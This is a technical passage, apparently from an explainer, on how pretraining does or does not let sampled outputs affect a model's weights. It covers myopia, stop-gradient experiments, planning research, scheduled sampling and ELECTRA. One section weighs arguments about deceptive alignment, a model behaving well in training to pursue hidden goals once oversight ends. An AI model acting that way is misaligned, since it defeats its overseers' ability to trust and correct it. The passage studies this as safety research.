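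The draw in question picked two items from a list of ten equally likely ones. It did not depend on the model's predictions and could not carry information about them, so it is not a counterexample to the inertness claim. Another user explained that it had merely shifted the sequence of random numbers. With the seed set to 2020, the next ordinary random number was 1.2372 without the extra draw and −0.3136 with it. The same user recommended a separate generator. PyTorch also provides a function, fork_rng, that restores the sequence to its earlier position after the extra draws.

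If sampling and training share a random number generator, sampled text can affect training. A program that generates text until the model produces an end marker makes more draws for a longer text, so the sample's length determines which random numbers the next training step receives. The step would only use one arbitrary set of random numbers instead of another, and the sampled words would still not enter the loss. But the weights would depend on a sampled output, so the claim that sampling is inert holds only if the extra draws leave the program's other random numbers unchanged.

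Developers do sample from models during pretraining, because generated text is a quick way to check progress. Karpathy's lecture *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* (2024) builds a program that trains a small copy of GPT-2 for 19,073 steps on 10 billion tokens. The program has the model continue the phrase "Hello, I'm a language model", first every 100 steps and later every 250. After 1,000 steps the continuations were mostly nonsense. Karpathy gave the sampler its own random number generator so that sampling would not affect the random numbers used for training.

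The sampling code in the lecture also affected training indirectly. It didn't work with torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that speeds up programs by reorganizing their calculations, so Karpathy turned the feature off, which slowed training. Reorganizing a calculation can also change its rounding, so a fair deletion test would need the same torch.compile setting in both runs. Otherwise, the weights might differ for reasons unrelated to the sampled tokens.

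### The random draws that do matter

Pretraining still involves chance, and three kinds of random draw commonly affect the final weights.

The program sets the initial weights before training starts, usually to small random numbers. The model has made no predictions at that point, so there is nothing to sample from.

Training programs also commonly shuffle the stored passages. The shuffle determines which passages share a batch and when the model trains on them, but it doesn't use the model's probabilities.

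The third is dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero during each forward pass so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Dropout comes closest to a sampled output because it happens inside the model and changes its predictions. But the odds are fixed in advance. In Thomas's model, each affected number had a 10 percent chance of being dropped, whether the model favored "down" or "sat". The draw determines which numbers become zero and doesn't produce a token that could enter a prefix or a target.

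Thomas tried to measure how much this randomness matters by changing the seeds for the initial weights and for the training loop, separately and together. Dropout was the only use of random numbers he identified in the training loop. He trained six new models for these comparisons, and some appear in more than one row.

| What differed between the runs | Loss on test text | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and training loop | 3.692, 3.673, 3.654 | 0.038 |
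| Training loop only | 3.692, 3.681, 3.681 | 0.011 |
| Initial weights only | 3.681, 3.674, 3.664 | 0.017 |

Thomas concluded that the initial weights matter quite a lot and the randomness during training matters fairly little. Three runs per row are too few to be confident about that ranking, but they show that chance alone can change the result by as much as some deliberate improvements. For example, limiting unusually large gradients had lowered his loss by only 0.014.

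Dropout is also becoming less common, which Thomas attributes to models usually going through the training text only once. Removing it lowered his own model's loss from 3.692 to 3.641. Without dropout, and with the order of the data fixed in advance, an ordinary training step need not draw any random numbers.

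## What earlier positions and earlier updates still pass on

A model's work at one position affects what comes later. When a model predicts "down" in "the cat sat down", it uses what it has already computed for "the" and "cat". This is compatible with the inertness claim because the influence travels through hidden states and weights, and neither depends on a token sampled from the model.

### Hidden states, weights and tokens

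Within a passage, attention carries information forward. At position 3, the model uses hidden states from positions 1 and 2, and backpropagation sends the gradient back along the same connections. The loss for "down" therefore also changes how the model processes "the" and "cat".

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write this out as a sum. Let θᵢ be the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ the loss at position j. For a passage with N predictions, the gradient is

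∇L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, with j running from i to N

"The cat sat down" has three predictions, which give six terms.

| Computation at | Loss for "cat" | Loss for "sat" | Loss for "down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "the" | own | passed back | passed back |
| 2, "cat" | – | own | passed back |
| 3, "sat" | – | – | own |

The own terms train each position to predict its next token, while the passed-back terms train it to produce hidden states that later positions can use. A passage of 4,096 tokens has 4,095 own terms and about 8.4 million passed-back terms, although many of the latter may be tiny.

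Between training steps, the weights carry the influence. If θ₀ are the starting weights and B₁ and B₂ the first two batches, then

θ₁ = F(θ₀, B₁) and θ₂ = F(θ₁, B₂)

The errors in the first step change the weights that the second step starts from. If the model had given "sat" a different probability in the first batch, it would have started the second batch with different weights. A model that could somehow control its own probabilities could influence its training this way, and the inertness claim does not rule this out.

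Positions also influence one another through the weights, which they all share. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* calls this circuit sharing. If training builds a computation into the weights because it helps at position 40, the model may also carry it out at position 10, where it is useless. The paper tests this on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represented some squares better than chance even though they had no bearing on which moves were legal next. The own terms had no detectable effect on these representations, the passed-back terms contributed a little, and circuit sharing apparently contributed more.

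Ordinary pretraining does not feed sampled tokens back into the input, so earlier positions cannot affect later ones this way. If the program did sample "ran" at position 2 and put it into the input at position 3 in place of "sat", the change would alter every later hidden state and loss in the passage.

### Three meanings of "myopic"

Writers on AI safety often call pretraining myopic, or short-sighted. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three things they might mean.

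A model is cognitively myopic if it doesn't consider the future at all. Pretraining doesn't reward cognitive myopia, since anticipating later text often helps predict the next token, as in janus's example of the chess player.

Value myopia means caring only about the accuracy of the next prediction. Pretraining doesn't reward this either, because of the passed-back terms. A model can lose a little accuracy on an easy token to gain more on a hard one later, and janus expects trained models to balance the two efficiently. Commenters on the post attributed this trade-off to limited capacity, since a model with capacity to spare wouldn't have to give up accuracy on either token.

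The third sense is consequence-blindness, which means choosing an output without regard to its effects. This sense does describe the pretraining task, as long as the data don't depend on the model.

Suppose two words follow a certain prefix equally often, and the text that follows is easy to predict after the first word but hard to predict after the second. A model that gives each word 50 percent has an expected loss of 0.69 at this position. If it shifted to 90 percent for the first word and 10 percent for the second, it would mostly produce predictable text when generating on its own, but its expected training loss at this position would rise to 1.20. The shift would not reduce its loss at later positions, because half of the training passages would still continue with the second word.

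So pretraining rewards thinking ahead and preparing for later tokens, but not favoring a token because it would make later text easier to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) builds the same restriction into its idea of a predictive model, which makes each output the best prediction it can and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

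### Oesterheld's toy model

The researcher Caspar Oesterheld, in a comment on janus's post, reduces the question to a model with three parts. The data are triples (x, z₁, z₂), and the model has to predict z₁ from x, then z₂ from x and z₁. The first part, f, turns x into a representation y that both predictions share:

y = f(x)

ẑ₁ = g₁(y)

ẑ₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

The hats mark predictions. The z₁ in the last line has no hat because training supplies the true first answer. Training adjusts f and g₁ to reduce the error on z₁, and f and g₂ to reduce the error on z₂.

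Nothing in this training pushes g₁ to make the second prediction easier. Suppose z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but depends on x in a complicated way when z₁ is 1. It would not help g₂ if g₁ predicted 0 more often, because g₂ receives the true z₁ whatever g₁ predicts.

g₁ also won't learn to pass hints to g₂. In Oesterheld's example, z₁ is the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ is the next one, so for x = 10 the answers are 55 and 89. In this example, g₁ is large enough to compute Fibonacci numbers and g₂ is not. Each number is the sum of the two before it, so g₂ could find 89 if it had 34 as well as 55. g₁ could supply both by answering 55.0000000000034. But g₂ receives a plain 55 from the data. Even if it did receive g₁'s answer, training would remove the extra digits, because they make the first answer slightly wrong and the error on z₂ doesn't affect the updates to g₁.

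(Thinking ahead is still useful to g₁. If working out z₁ requires working out z₂ first, training will reward it for doing so.)

The shared part, f, differs in that both errors adjust it. If its capacity is limited, training will trade some accuracy on z₁ for a larger gain on z₂, and when z₁ is easy, most of f's capacity will go to z₂. Still, training doesn't push f to change g₁'s answer for the sake of z₂.

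For f, this depends on the use of the true first answer. Suppose training used the model's own answer instead:

ẑ₂ = g₂(f(x), g₁(f(x)))

Now f affects the second error by two routes, through y and through g₁'s answer. The gradient along the second route would train f to make g₁ produce answers that help g₂, such as a 55 with extra digits. A stop-gradient on g₁'s answer would block that gradient, but the model's own answer would still be in the input.

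Unlike the toy model, a transformer has no separate g₁, since the same weights help make every prediction. The logits at each position correspond to g₁'s output. They are used only to compute the loss at their own position, so the gradient from a later loss reaches earlier hidden states but never earlier logits.

### Blocking the passed-back gradient

Researchers can put stop-gradients into the attention layers to measure how much the gradients passed back from later positions matter. Later positions can still attend to earlier hidden states, but training no longer adjusts those states to reduce the loss at later positions.

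janus describes an informal experiment of this kind at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The team trained four ordinary transformers and four with stop-gradients, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all on the same data, and tuned the training settings separately for each design. The stop-gradients did almost no harm to the smallest model, but the cost grew with size. Conjecture published no figures, and janus warns against treating the result as strong evidence.

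Hidden states often contain information about later tokens, and *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* by Wu, Morris and Levine offers two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and that happens to be useful at later positions too.

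In one of janus's examples, a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" begins retrieving the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". janus takes this as preparation for later tokens, but it could also be a breadcrumb if the location helps a little in predicting the less likely next words.

Wu, Morris and Levine first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number x and the result of a coin flip that succeeds with probability p. The correct answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers if the flip succeeds, and x itself if it fails. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small two-layer model, so it does better to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it.

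| Error after | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Stop-gradient training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26, so the stop-gradient models learned very little. The ordinary models learned to store the sines, which could be read off the hidden states after the first layer. These models did well even at p = 0.01, where about 90 percent of the stored values are never used.

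On real text the difference was much smaller. The team trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the stop-gradient model 3.40, while a model that could not read any earlier positions reached 5.33. The stop-gradient model therefore kept about 94 percent of the benefit of reading earlier text, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation.

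They also estimated how much preparing for later tokens worsens the current prediction. Another model read its earlier hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary model, so it could devote all its own computation to the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

To test larger sizes, the team continued training eight models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between ordinary and stop-gradient training grew with size, as Conjecture had also found. However, these models had already been pretrained the ordinary way, so the stop-gradient versions started with whatever preparation they had learned then. Some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of switching to stop-gradient training.

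The gap was much larger in the tiny models trained on children's stories than in GPT-2, perhaps partly because the methods differed. Wu, Morris and Levine let later losses train the weights that convert earlier hidden states into the form attention uses. The children's-story experiment blocked that signal too, which made it harder for the model to learn to use earlier text at all. The restricted models still represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones. Preparation seemed to matter more for representing a less local property, how far into the original story a token came.

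If preparing for later tokens interferes with predicting the next one, separating the two tasks should help. Monea and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra "predict" slot after every token, where the model makes its prediction. Only positions soon after the slot can read it, so the ordinary positions can specialize in storing information. The loss fell by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion.

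One control suggests that the improvement grows with size for some reason other than a worsening conflict. This control had the same extra slots and did the same amount of computation, but its slots handled both jobs.

| Parameters | Standard | Extra slots, jobs together | Extra slots, jobs separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53M | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 379M | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 1.68B | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

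Separating the jobs accounted for about 0.02 of the improvement at every size. The rest of the improvement, including all of its growth across sizes, came from the extra slots. These results are from single runs, but the team repeated the comparison with three seeds at 131 million parameters and found the differences significant. The conflict between the two jobs therefore appears to be real but small, at least up to this size.

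### Words chosen in advance

Other recent work looks for plans inside trained models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it.

One test uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest always predicted "a", and only the largest reliably predicted "an" where it was correct. Switching off the internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely, so the model was using those features.

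Pretraining rewards this kind of foresight. "An" is the better prediction because human writers would use it before "accountant". A model that avoided "an" to steer the sentence towards an easier noun would have a higher loss.

Evidence for longer plans is mixed. The same Qwen-3 models often found a rhyme for the second line of a couplet, but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined models from three families and found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all of them, more clearly in larger models. Replacing that information affected only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The others went back to the original rhyme word when producing the rhyme.

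*What's the plan?* (2026) also reports planning across 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Pushing a model's hidden states towards a different rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words before it. But this intervention puts a plan into the model, so it is stronger evidence that the model can follow a plan than that it makes its own. Many of the models in this line of work were also trained further after pretraining, which makes it harder to tell where their planning came from.

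### Long-term goals

Some researchers have used the structure of pretraining to argue that it is unlikely to produce dangerous goals. David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own goals behaves well during training so that it can pursue them once oversight ends. Such a model would need goals that extend beyond the current training episode and an awareness that it is in training.

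Wheaton argues that pretraining encourages neither long-term goals nor awareness of training. The output for one token isn't used to calculate or score the next, so there is no incentive to do worse on the current word for the sake of a future one. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, each of which has to reduce the loss right away. Slightly longer-term goals would compete with accurate prediction before they made deception worthwhile. Awareness of training would be useless to a model without long-term goals, so the gradient should not favor either before the other exists.

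The first step is too strong, because hidden states affect later losses even though outputs don't. The passed-back terms can favor losing some accuracy at the current position to gain more at later ones. A corrected version still supports much of Wheaton's conclusion. The sacrifice in the GPT-2 experiment was tiny, and this kind of preparation ends with the passage, because no gradient runs from one passage to the hidden states of another. It also serves only to predict text that is already fixed, which is very different from a goal about the world after training.

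The argument about small steps is weaker. It assumes that long-term goals and awareness of training would have to arise because they help with deception, but either might come from the training text. People with long-term goals wrote much of that text, and some of it describes how developers train language models. Representing those goals and the training process would help a model predict the text, so these representations could be useful before deception is, although representing the goals doesn't give the model those goals.

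In the same post that calls pretraining consequence-blind, janus makes a more general reply, that what training rewards doesn't settle what the trained model is like. Two models can make the same predictions on every stored passage, and so get the same loss, for different reasons. One might simply predict text, while the other predicts it well as a means to something else. Wheaton's argument bears on how gradient descent could arrive at the second model, but it doesn't show that training would correct that model if it did arise.

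Hubinger and colleagues take a similar view, although they are fairly optimistic about prediction. They think it may be the easiest training goal to get a model to adopt, because it is so simple. But they say that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, its behavior on unfamiliar inputs could be anything. Free-running generation can produce such inputs, as in Greenblatt's example of the mismatched hashes. janus did not see how to check whether a model's internal computation is myopic, and would consider finding a way to do so a huge success.

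## Scheduled sampling and other ways to put model tokens in the input

In free-running generation, the prefix soon contains the model's own mistakes, and teacher forcing never trains the model on such prefixes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The earlier calculation, in which a 1 percent chance of error per token gives about an 87 percent chance of at least one error in 200 tokens, assumes the error rate stays at 1 percent. With exposure bias, the rate may rise after the first mistake, because the model is then reading a kind of text it never trained on.

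This is hard to measure directly. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation*, compared a translation model's accuracy when given true prefixes with its accuracy when translating freely, and the gap widened quickly towards the ends of sentences. But their comparison counts many departures from the reference as errors even when the free translation is good.

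Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, doubts that exposure bias is a separate problem. By the chain rule, maximizing a stored text's probability means predicting each token from the true tokens before it, so the use of true prefixes follows from the training goal. A model that learned the distribution of the text well enough would also generate well. Schmidt therefore attributes the problem to poor generalization, and thinks the proposed remedies mostly work by reducing overfitting.

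### A failure that comes from the true prefix

The calculation of accumulating errors also depends on the assumption that the model predicts well from true prefixes. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed their path-finding task to show that this assumption can fail. The model has to pick the one path that reaches the goal and write it out. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs until it fitted them perfectly, then tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for paths of five nodes, including the start.

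| Model | 2 paths | 5 paths | 10 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT, trained from scratch | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-2 Large, already pretrained | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| Mamba, trained from scratch | 48.5 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| Picking a path at random | 50 | 20 | 10 |

The models had learned to follow a path but not to choose one, so the whole failure happened at the first step and errors hardly accumulated after it. When the researchers put a random neighbor of the start node into the prefix, the models followed that path to its end at least 95 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the small GPT received the correct first node, it nearly always finished the path, even on paths of length 40.

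Two changes to the training at least partly fixed this problem. When trained to write the path backwards from the goal, all three models scored above 98 percent on these graphs. The second change, teacherless training, replaces the answer in the input with copies of a dummy token but keeps the true path as the target, so the model can't look up the next node from the previous one. GPT-2 Large then scored between 97.8 and 99.9 percent. The models trained from scratch mostly scored zero because they could not fit even the training graphs.

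Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, kept ordinary teacher forcing but rearranged the data. In part of the training set, they inserted a copy of a later stretch of the path before the first step, between special markers. On graphs with two, five and twenty short paths, accuracy rose from 50, 20 and 5 percent, respectively, to 100 percent. With two paths of length ten, ordinary generation stayed close to chance, but one version of the model reached 91 percent when it first generated a stretch of the path to use as a goal. So true prefixes don't always cause the failure, which depends on the order in which the text reveals information. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text generation has the same problem.

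None of these fixes puts the model's own tokens into the training input. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that doing so would not help, because such methods assume the model has already learned to predict well from true prefixes. They did not test this claim. A wrong first node in the input would at least keep the model from using the shortcut to predict the second.

### The scheduled sampling algorithm

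In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues proposed the best-known way of mixing model tokens into training. The program processes each stored sequence from left to right.

1. The model reads the prefix and gives probabilities for the next token. The program adds the loss for the true token.
2. The program flips a weighted coin. With probability ε, the true token becomes the next input. Otherwise the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, or takes the most probable one.
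3. The chosen token joins the prefix, and the program moves on to the next position, where the target is again the stored token.

After the last position, the program updates the weights from the total loss as usual. The procedure is teacher forcing when ε is 1, and when ε is 0 the model receives only its own tokens as input, as in free-running generation.

Early in training the model's samples are close to random, so the team started with ε near 1 and lowered it over time. They suggested three schedules. In each, i is the training step number and the developer chooses the other values. The last three columns show the share of true tokens under settings that Liu and colleagues later used for translation, after an initial period of pure teacher forcing.

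| Schedule | ε at step i | Step 100,000 | Step 200,000 | Step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | max(m, k − ci) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Exponential | kⁱ | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Inverse sigmoid | k / (k + exp(i/k)) | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

Bengio and colleagues flipped the coin separately for every token. Flipping it once per sequence gave much worse results, probably because errors accumulated in the sequences that the model generated entirely by itself.

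Sampled outputs do affect training in this procedure. After "the cat", the model in the earlier example gave "down" a probability of 0.61, although the text continues with "sat". If the program draws "down", the model reads "the cat down" at the next position, which changes all the later losses and therefore the weights.

The example also exposes an awkward feature of the method. The stored text is "the cat sat down", so the target after "the cat down" is still "down". The program is now training the model to write "the cat down down". A sensible writer who had already written "the cat down" would carry on differently, but nobody has written that continuation, and the program has only the stored text to score against. (On-policy distillation, a later answer to exposure bias, gets around this by having a teacher model score the text that the student wrote.)

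In these experiments, no gradient passed through the sampling step. The loss at a later position changed how the model used a sampled token as input, but not how likely it was to produce that token. In Oesterheld's toy model, this corresponds to feeding the first answer into the second prediction with a stop-gradient in between. Training still gives the model no incentive to choose early words that make later ones easier to predict.

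### Better captions and parse trees

The team's main test was captioning photographs. They trained a recurrent network on 75,000 images with five human captions each and tested it on another 5,000. BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure how closely a generated caption matches the human ones.

| Tokens in the training input | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| True tokens only | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
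| Same, with uniformly random tokens instead of the model's | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the model's own tokens | 11.2 | 49.7 |

The third row is a control. Uniformly random tokens don't resemble the mistakes the model would make, so any gain from them must come from noise in general. They produced 0.4 of the 1.8-point gain in BLEU-4 and 1.4 of the 2.6-point gain in CIDEr. The share of the benefit that came from practice with the model's own mistakes therefore depends on the measure, and Schmidt's explanation could account for a fair part of the benefit.

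Scheduled sampling also helped in parsing, where the network writes out a sentence's grammatical structure, called a parse tree, as a sequence of symbols. The F1 score, which combines the share of the structure the network finds and the share of its answers that are right, rose from 86.54 to 88.08 without dropout and from 87.0 to 88.68 with it. A network trained only on its own tokens often produced output that wasn't a valid tree.

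The parsing result is a little surprising because most sentences have only one correct parse and the ordinary model already made few mistakes, so there was little exposure bias to correct. With only 40,000 training sentences, the network was overfitting, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether sampling had helped by reducing overfitting or by reducing the mismatch between training and generation.

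Training these recurrent networks took about as long with this method as with teacher forcing. The team also used it in their winning entry to the 2015 captioning contest on the same image set, MSCOCO.

### Huszár's objection

Huszár (2015) showed in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling trains a model toward the wrong probabilities. Even with unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, minimizing the loss does not produce a model that matches the distribution of the text.

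The derivation uses sequences of two symbols, x₁ and x₂. Let P be their true distribution and Q the model's. If the program keeps the true x₁ in the input, the best second prediction is P(x₂ | x₁), as usual. If the program replaces x₁ with a symbol z drawn from the model, the target x₂ still comes from the stored pair, but the input no longer contains x₁. Because z is drawn independently of the stored pair, the targets that follow any given z have the distribution P(x₂), the overall frequencies of the second symbol.

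Apart from a constant, the whole loss is

KL[P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)] + ε · E_{z∼P} KL[P(x₂|z) ‖ Q(x₂|z)] + (1 − ε) · E_{z∼Q} KL[P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂|z)]

where E_{z∼P} means the average over symbols z drawn from P. The first term trains the first prediction. The second covers the inputs that the program kept, and the third those it replaced.

For any given z, the last two terms pull the prediction towards different distributions. The best compromise is their average, weighted by how often each case occurs:

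Q(x₂|z) = [ε P(z) P(x₂|z) + (1 − ε) Q(z) P(x₂)] / [ε P(z) + (1 − ε) Q(z)]

Here P(z) and Q(z) are the probabilities of z as the first symbol. If the model has these right, they cancel, leaving

Q(x₂|z) = ε P(x₂|z) + (1 − ε) P(x₂)

Holding the first symbol's probabilities at their true values is reasonable for the algorithm as Bengio and colleagues ran it. No gradient passes through the sampling step, so only the first symbol's own loss trains those probabilities, and a flexible enough model can learn them correctly.

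Suppose the data contain only the pairs AA and BB, in equal numbers, so A should follow A with probability 1. With 800 training pairs and ε set to 0.5, the program keeps the first symbol in 400 pairs. The model reads A in 200 of these, and the target is always A. In the other 400 pairs, the program draws the first symbol from the model, which produces A 200 times. Half of these draws replace the A of an AA pair and half replace the B of a BB pair, so the target is A 100 times and B 100 times. In total, the model reads A 400 times and the target is A in 300 of those cases, so the best probability it can give to A following A is 0.75 instead of 1.

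If the program samples every input, the best prediction falls to 0.5, and the first symbol no longer helps the model predict the second. When generating, the model would write AB or BA half the time, although neither occurs in the data. At ε = 0.5 it would do so a quarter of the time. With teacher forcing, it would learn the exact probabilities in this example.

The loss is no longer a proper scoring rule. Huszár concludes that as ε approaches zero, training pushes the model to learn which symbols are common at each position and to ignore the preceding ones. A recurrent network could do this with little more than a counter. It would recover well from mistakes, but only because its predictions would not depend on the prefix.

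Huszár speculates that scheduled sampling won a contest because the team stopped training before the model got near the wrong optimum. He suggests that a lucky combination of early stopping, random restarts, the network's design and the schedule for ε produced an improvement. He offers no experiment to support this.

The choice of tasks may be another part of the answer. A captioning model receives the photograph as well as the prefix, and a parser receives the whole sentence. If the source fully determined the output, the right second symbol would be the same whatever the first input was, so P(x₂ | x₁) and P(x₂) would be equal for that source and the objection would not apply. Parsing comes close to this. In ordinary pretraining, by contrast, the model has only the preceding text from which to predict the next word, so replacing part of that text removes information it needs.

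Huszár accepts that teacher-forced models often generate poor text, but he blames the loss rather than the prefixes. Cross-entropy penalizes a model severely for giving real text a low probability, and much less for giving some probability to nonsense. He would prefer to minimize the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL[Q ‖ P], which penalizes nonsense more heavily. That is impractical to minimize directly, so he suggests approximating it with a variant of the generative adversarial networks described earlier.

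### Two passes for transformers

Drawing tokens one after another is far too slow for transformers. Duckworth and colleagues measured a 360-fold slowdown. To avoid it, they run the model twice, as do Mihaylova and Martins in a similar method published the same year.

The first pass is ordinary teacher forcing. It gives a probability distribution at every position, and the program draws a token from each distribution in parallel. The program then builds a mixed sequence, choosing either the true token or the drawn one at each position, and runs the second pass on it. The loss is computed from the second pass, with the true tokens as targets.

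The result differs slightly from the original method. Suppose the first pass draws "dog" after "the" and "down" after "the cat". If the program chooses both, the second pass reads "the dog down", but the model drew "down" as a continuation of "the cat". More passes can correct this. The second pass can redraw the third token after "the dog", the next can redraw the fourth, and each pass settles one more position. Duckworth and colleagues prove that if every token comes from the model and there are at least as many passes as tokens, the mixed text has exactly the same distribution as free-running generation. With ten passes, however, their dialogue model trained at 10 steps per second instead of 35, and its scores were not clearly better than with one pass.

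Papers on scheduled sampling define the mixing probability in opposite directions, which makes settings easy to misread. Bengio and colleagues and Liu and colleagues define it as the probability of using the true token, while Duckworth and colleagues define it as the probability of using the model's token. Under the latter definition, a value of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the inputs true.

The table compares teacher forcing with one parallel pass and an even mix. Beam search, unlike greedy decoding, keeps several partial outputs and picks the most probable complete one.

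| Task and measure | Teacher forcing | Parallel scheduled sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies, BLEU | 14.11 | 14.55 |
| Summaries, 60M parameters, greedy, ROUGE-L | 28.66 | 31.16 |
| Summaries, 60M parameters, beam search, ROUGE-L | 34.42 | 34.76 |
| Summaries, 210M parameters, greedy, ROUGE-L | 37.91 | 38.35 |
| Summaries, 210M parameters, beam search, ROUGE-L | 39.83 | 39.09 |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 28.74 | 28.57 |
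| Small images, FID (lower is better) | 52.39 | 41.47 |

For text, the benefit is largest with a small model and greedy decoding, and it mostly vanishes with a larger model or more careful decoding. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 1.6 BLEU points on dialogue, but in the detailed results the best setting averaged 14.73 over five runs, 0.62 above teacher forcing. That setting used only true tokens for the first 40,000 of its 50,000 steps. A model that always read its own tokens scored 5.63.

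Liu and colleagues got a different result for translation. Scheduled sampling raised the English–German score from 27.90 to 28.40 for a standard transformer and from 28.90 to 29.62 for a larger one, but it lowered ROUGE-L on summaries of news articles from 41.19 to 40.59. They suspected that the method was limited by treating all positions alike, because a model translating from its own tokens makes more errors near the end. When they used the model's tokens more often at later positions as well as later in training, the larger translation model reached 30.16 and the news summaries reached 41.61.

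When their version uses the model's output in the second pass, it takes an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities from the first pass, instead of drawing a token. Only the coin flip is random. Unlike a drawn token, the average changes smoothly with the probabilities.

### TeaForN, which feeds back outputs without drawing them

*TeaForN* (Goodman, Ding and Soricut, 2020) also does without the coin flip. It stacks several copies of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the output, during training. The first copy uses ordinary teacher forcing. In "the cat sat down", it reads "the" and has to predict "cat". Its output at that position, a list of numbers from which the model normally computes the logits, becomes the input to the second copy, which has to predict "sat". A third copy could predict "down". The copies can share weights, and developers keep only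 the first after training.

This resembles DeepSeek's multi-token prediction, except that DeepSeek's extra module receives the true token "cat", while TeaForN's second copy receives what the first copy computed, right or wrong. All the targets are still stored tokens, and all positions can still run in parallel.

Because no token is sampled, the gradient can pass from the second copy's loss back into the first copy's output. Unlike in scheduled sampling, the first copy therefore learns both to make "cat" probable and to give outputs that make "sat" easier to predict. Goodman and colleagues count this as an advantage because if the first copy favours a near-synonym of the true word, the second copy can still predict what follows, so the near-synonym adds less to the loss than an unrelated word would. In Oesterheld's terms, the error on the second answer now trains the first answer too. Goodman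 and colleagues give the later copies' losses a smaller weight to limit the damage to ordinary next-token accuracy.

The gains were small. With two copies, a large English–French translation model improved from 42.33 to 42.73 BLEU, while the English–German score rose only from 29.20 to 29.30. Three copies did worse than two. For a smaller model, beam search eliminated the benefit. On two news summarization tests, ROUGE-L rose by 0.2 and 0.3 points. Perhaps more usefully, the summarization model matched its earlier scores without beam search, which cut the computation needed to generate a summary to about an eighth. When Liu and colleagues tried both methods on English–German translation, TeaForN scored slightly higher than plain scheduled sampling with the standard model and slightly lower with the larger one.

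### ELECTRA, which trains on another model's guesses

The methods so far were tested mostly on translation, captioning and similar tasks. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) made sampled tokens a regular part of pretraining, though for a model that doesn't write text. The model reads text in both directions and learns to represent it for tasks such as classification and question answering.

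Training uses two networks. The program hides about 15 percent of the tokens in a passage, and the smaller network, the generator, gives probabilities for each missing token. The program draws from these probabilities to fill the gaps. If "sat" is missing from "the cat sat down", it might draw "ran". The larger network, the discriminator, then reads "the cat ran down" and classifies each token as original or replaced. The correct labels here are original, original, replaced, original. If the program had drawn "sat", all four labels would be original.

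The draw therefore affects both the discriminator's input and the answer it is scored against. The third answer is "replaced" if the draw is "ran" and "original" if it is "sat". The program determines this answer by comparing the drawn token with the stored text, so it depends on both.

The generator trains on the stored tokens with cross-entropy loss. No gradient passes back to it through the sampling step, though the sampled tokens still affect it indirectly, because the discriminator's loss updates the token embeddings that the two networks share. The generator also gets no reward for fooling the discriminator. Clark and colleagues tried adding such a reward with reinforcement learning, but the generator filled blanks less accurately (58 percent instead of 65) and its guesses became less varied. The method worked best with a generator a quarter to half the size of the discriminator. A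 stronger generator may have made the discriminator's task too hard.

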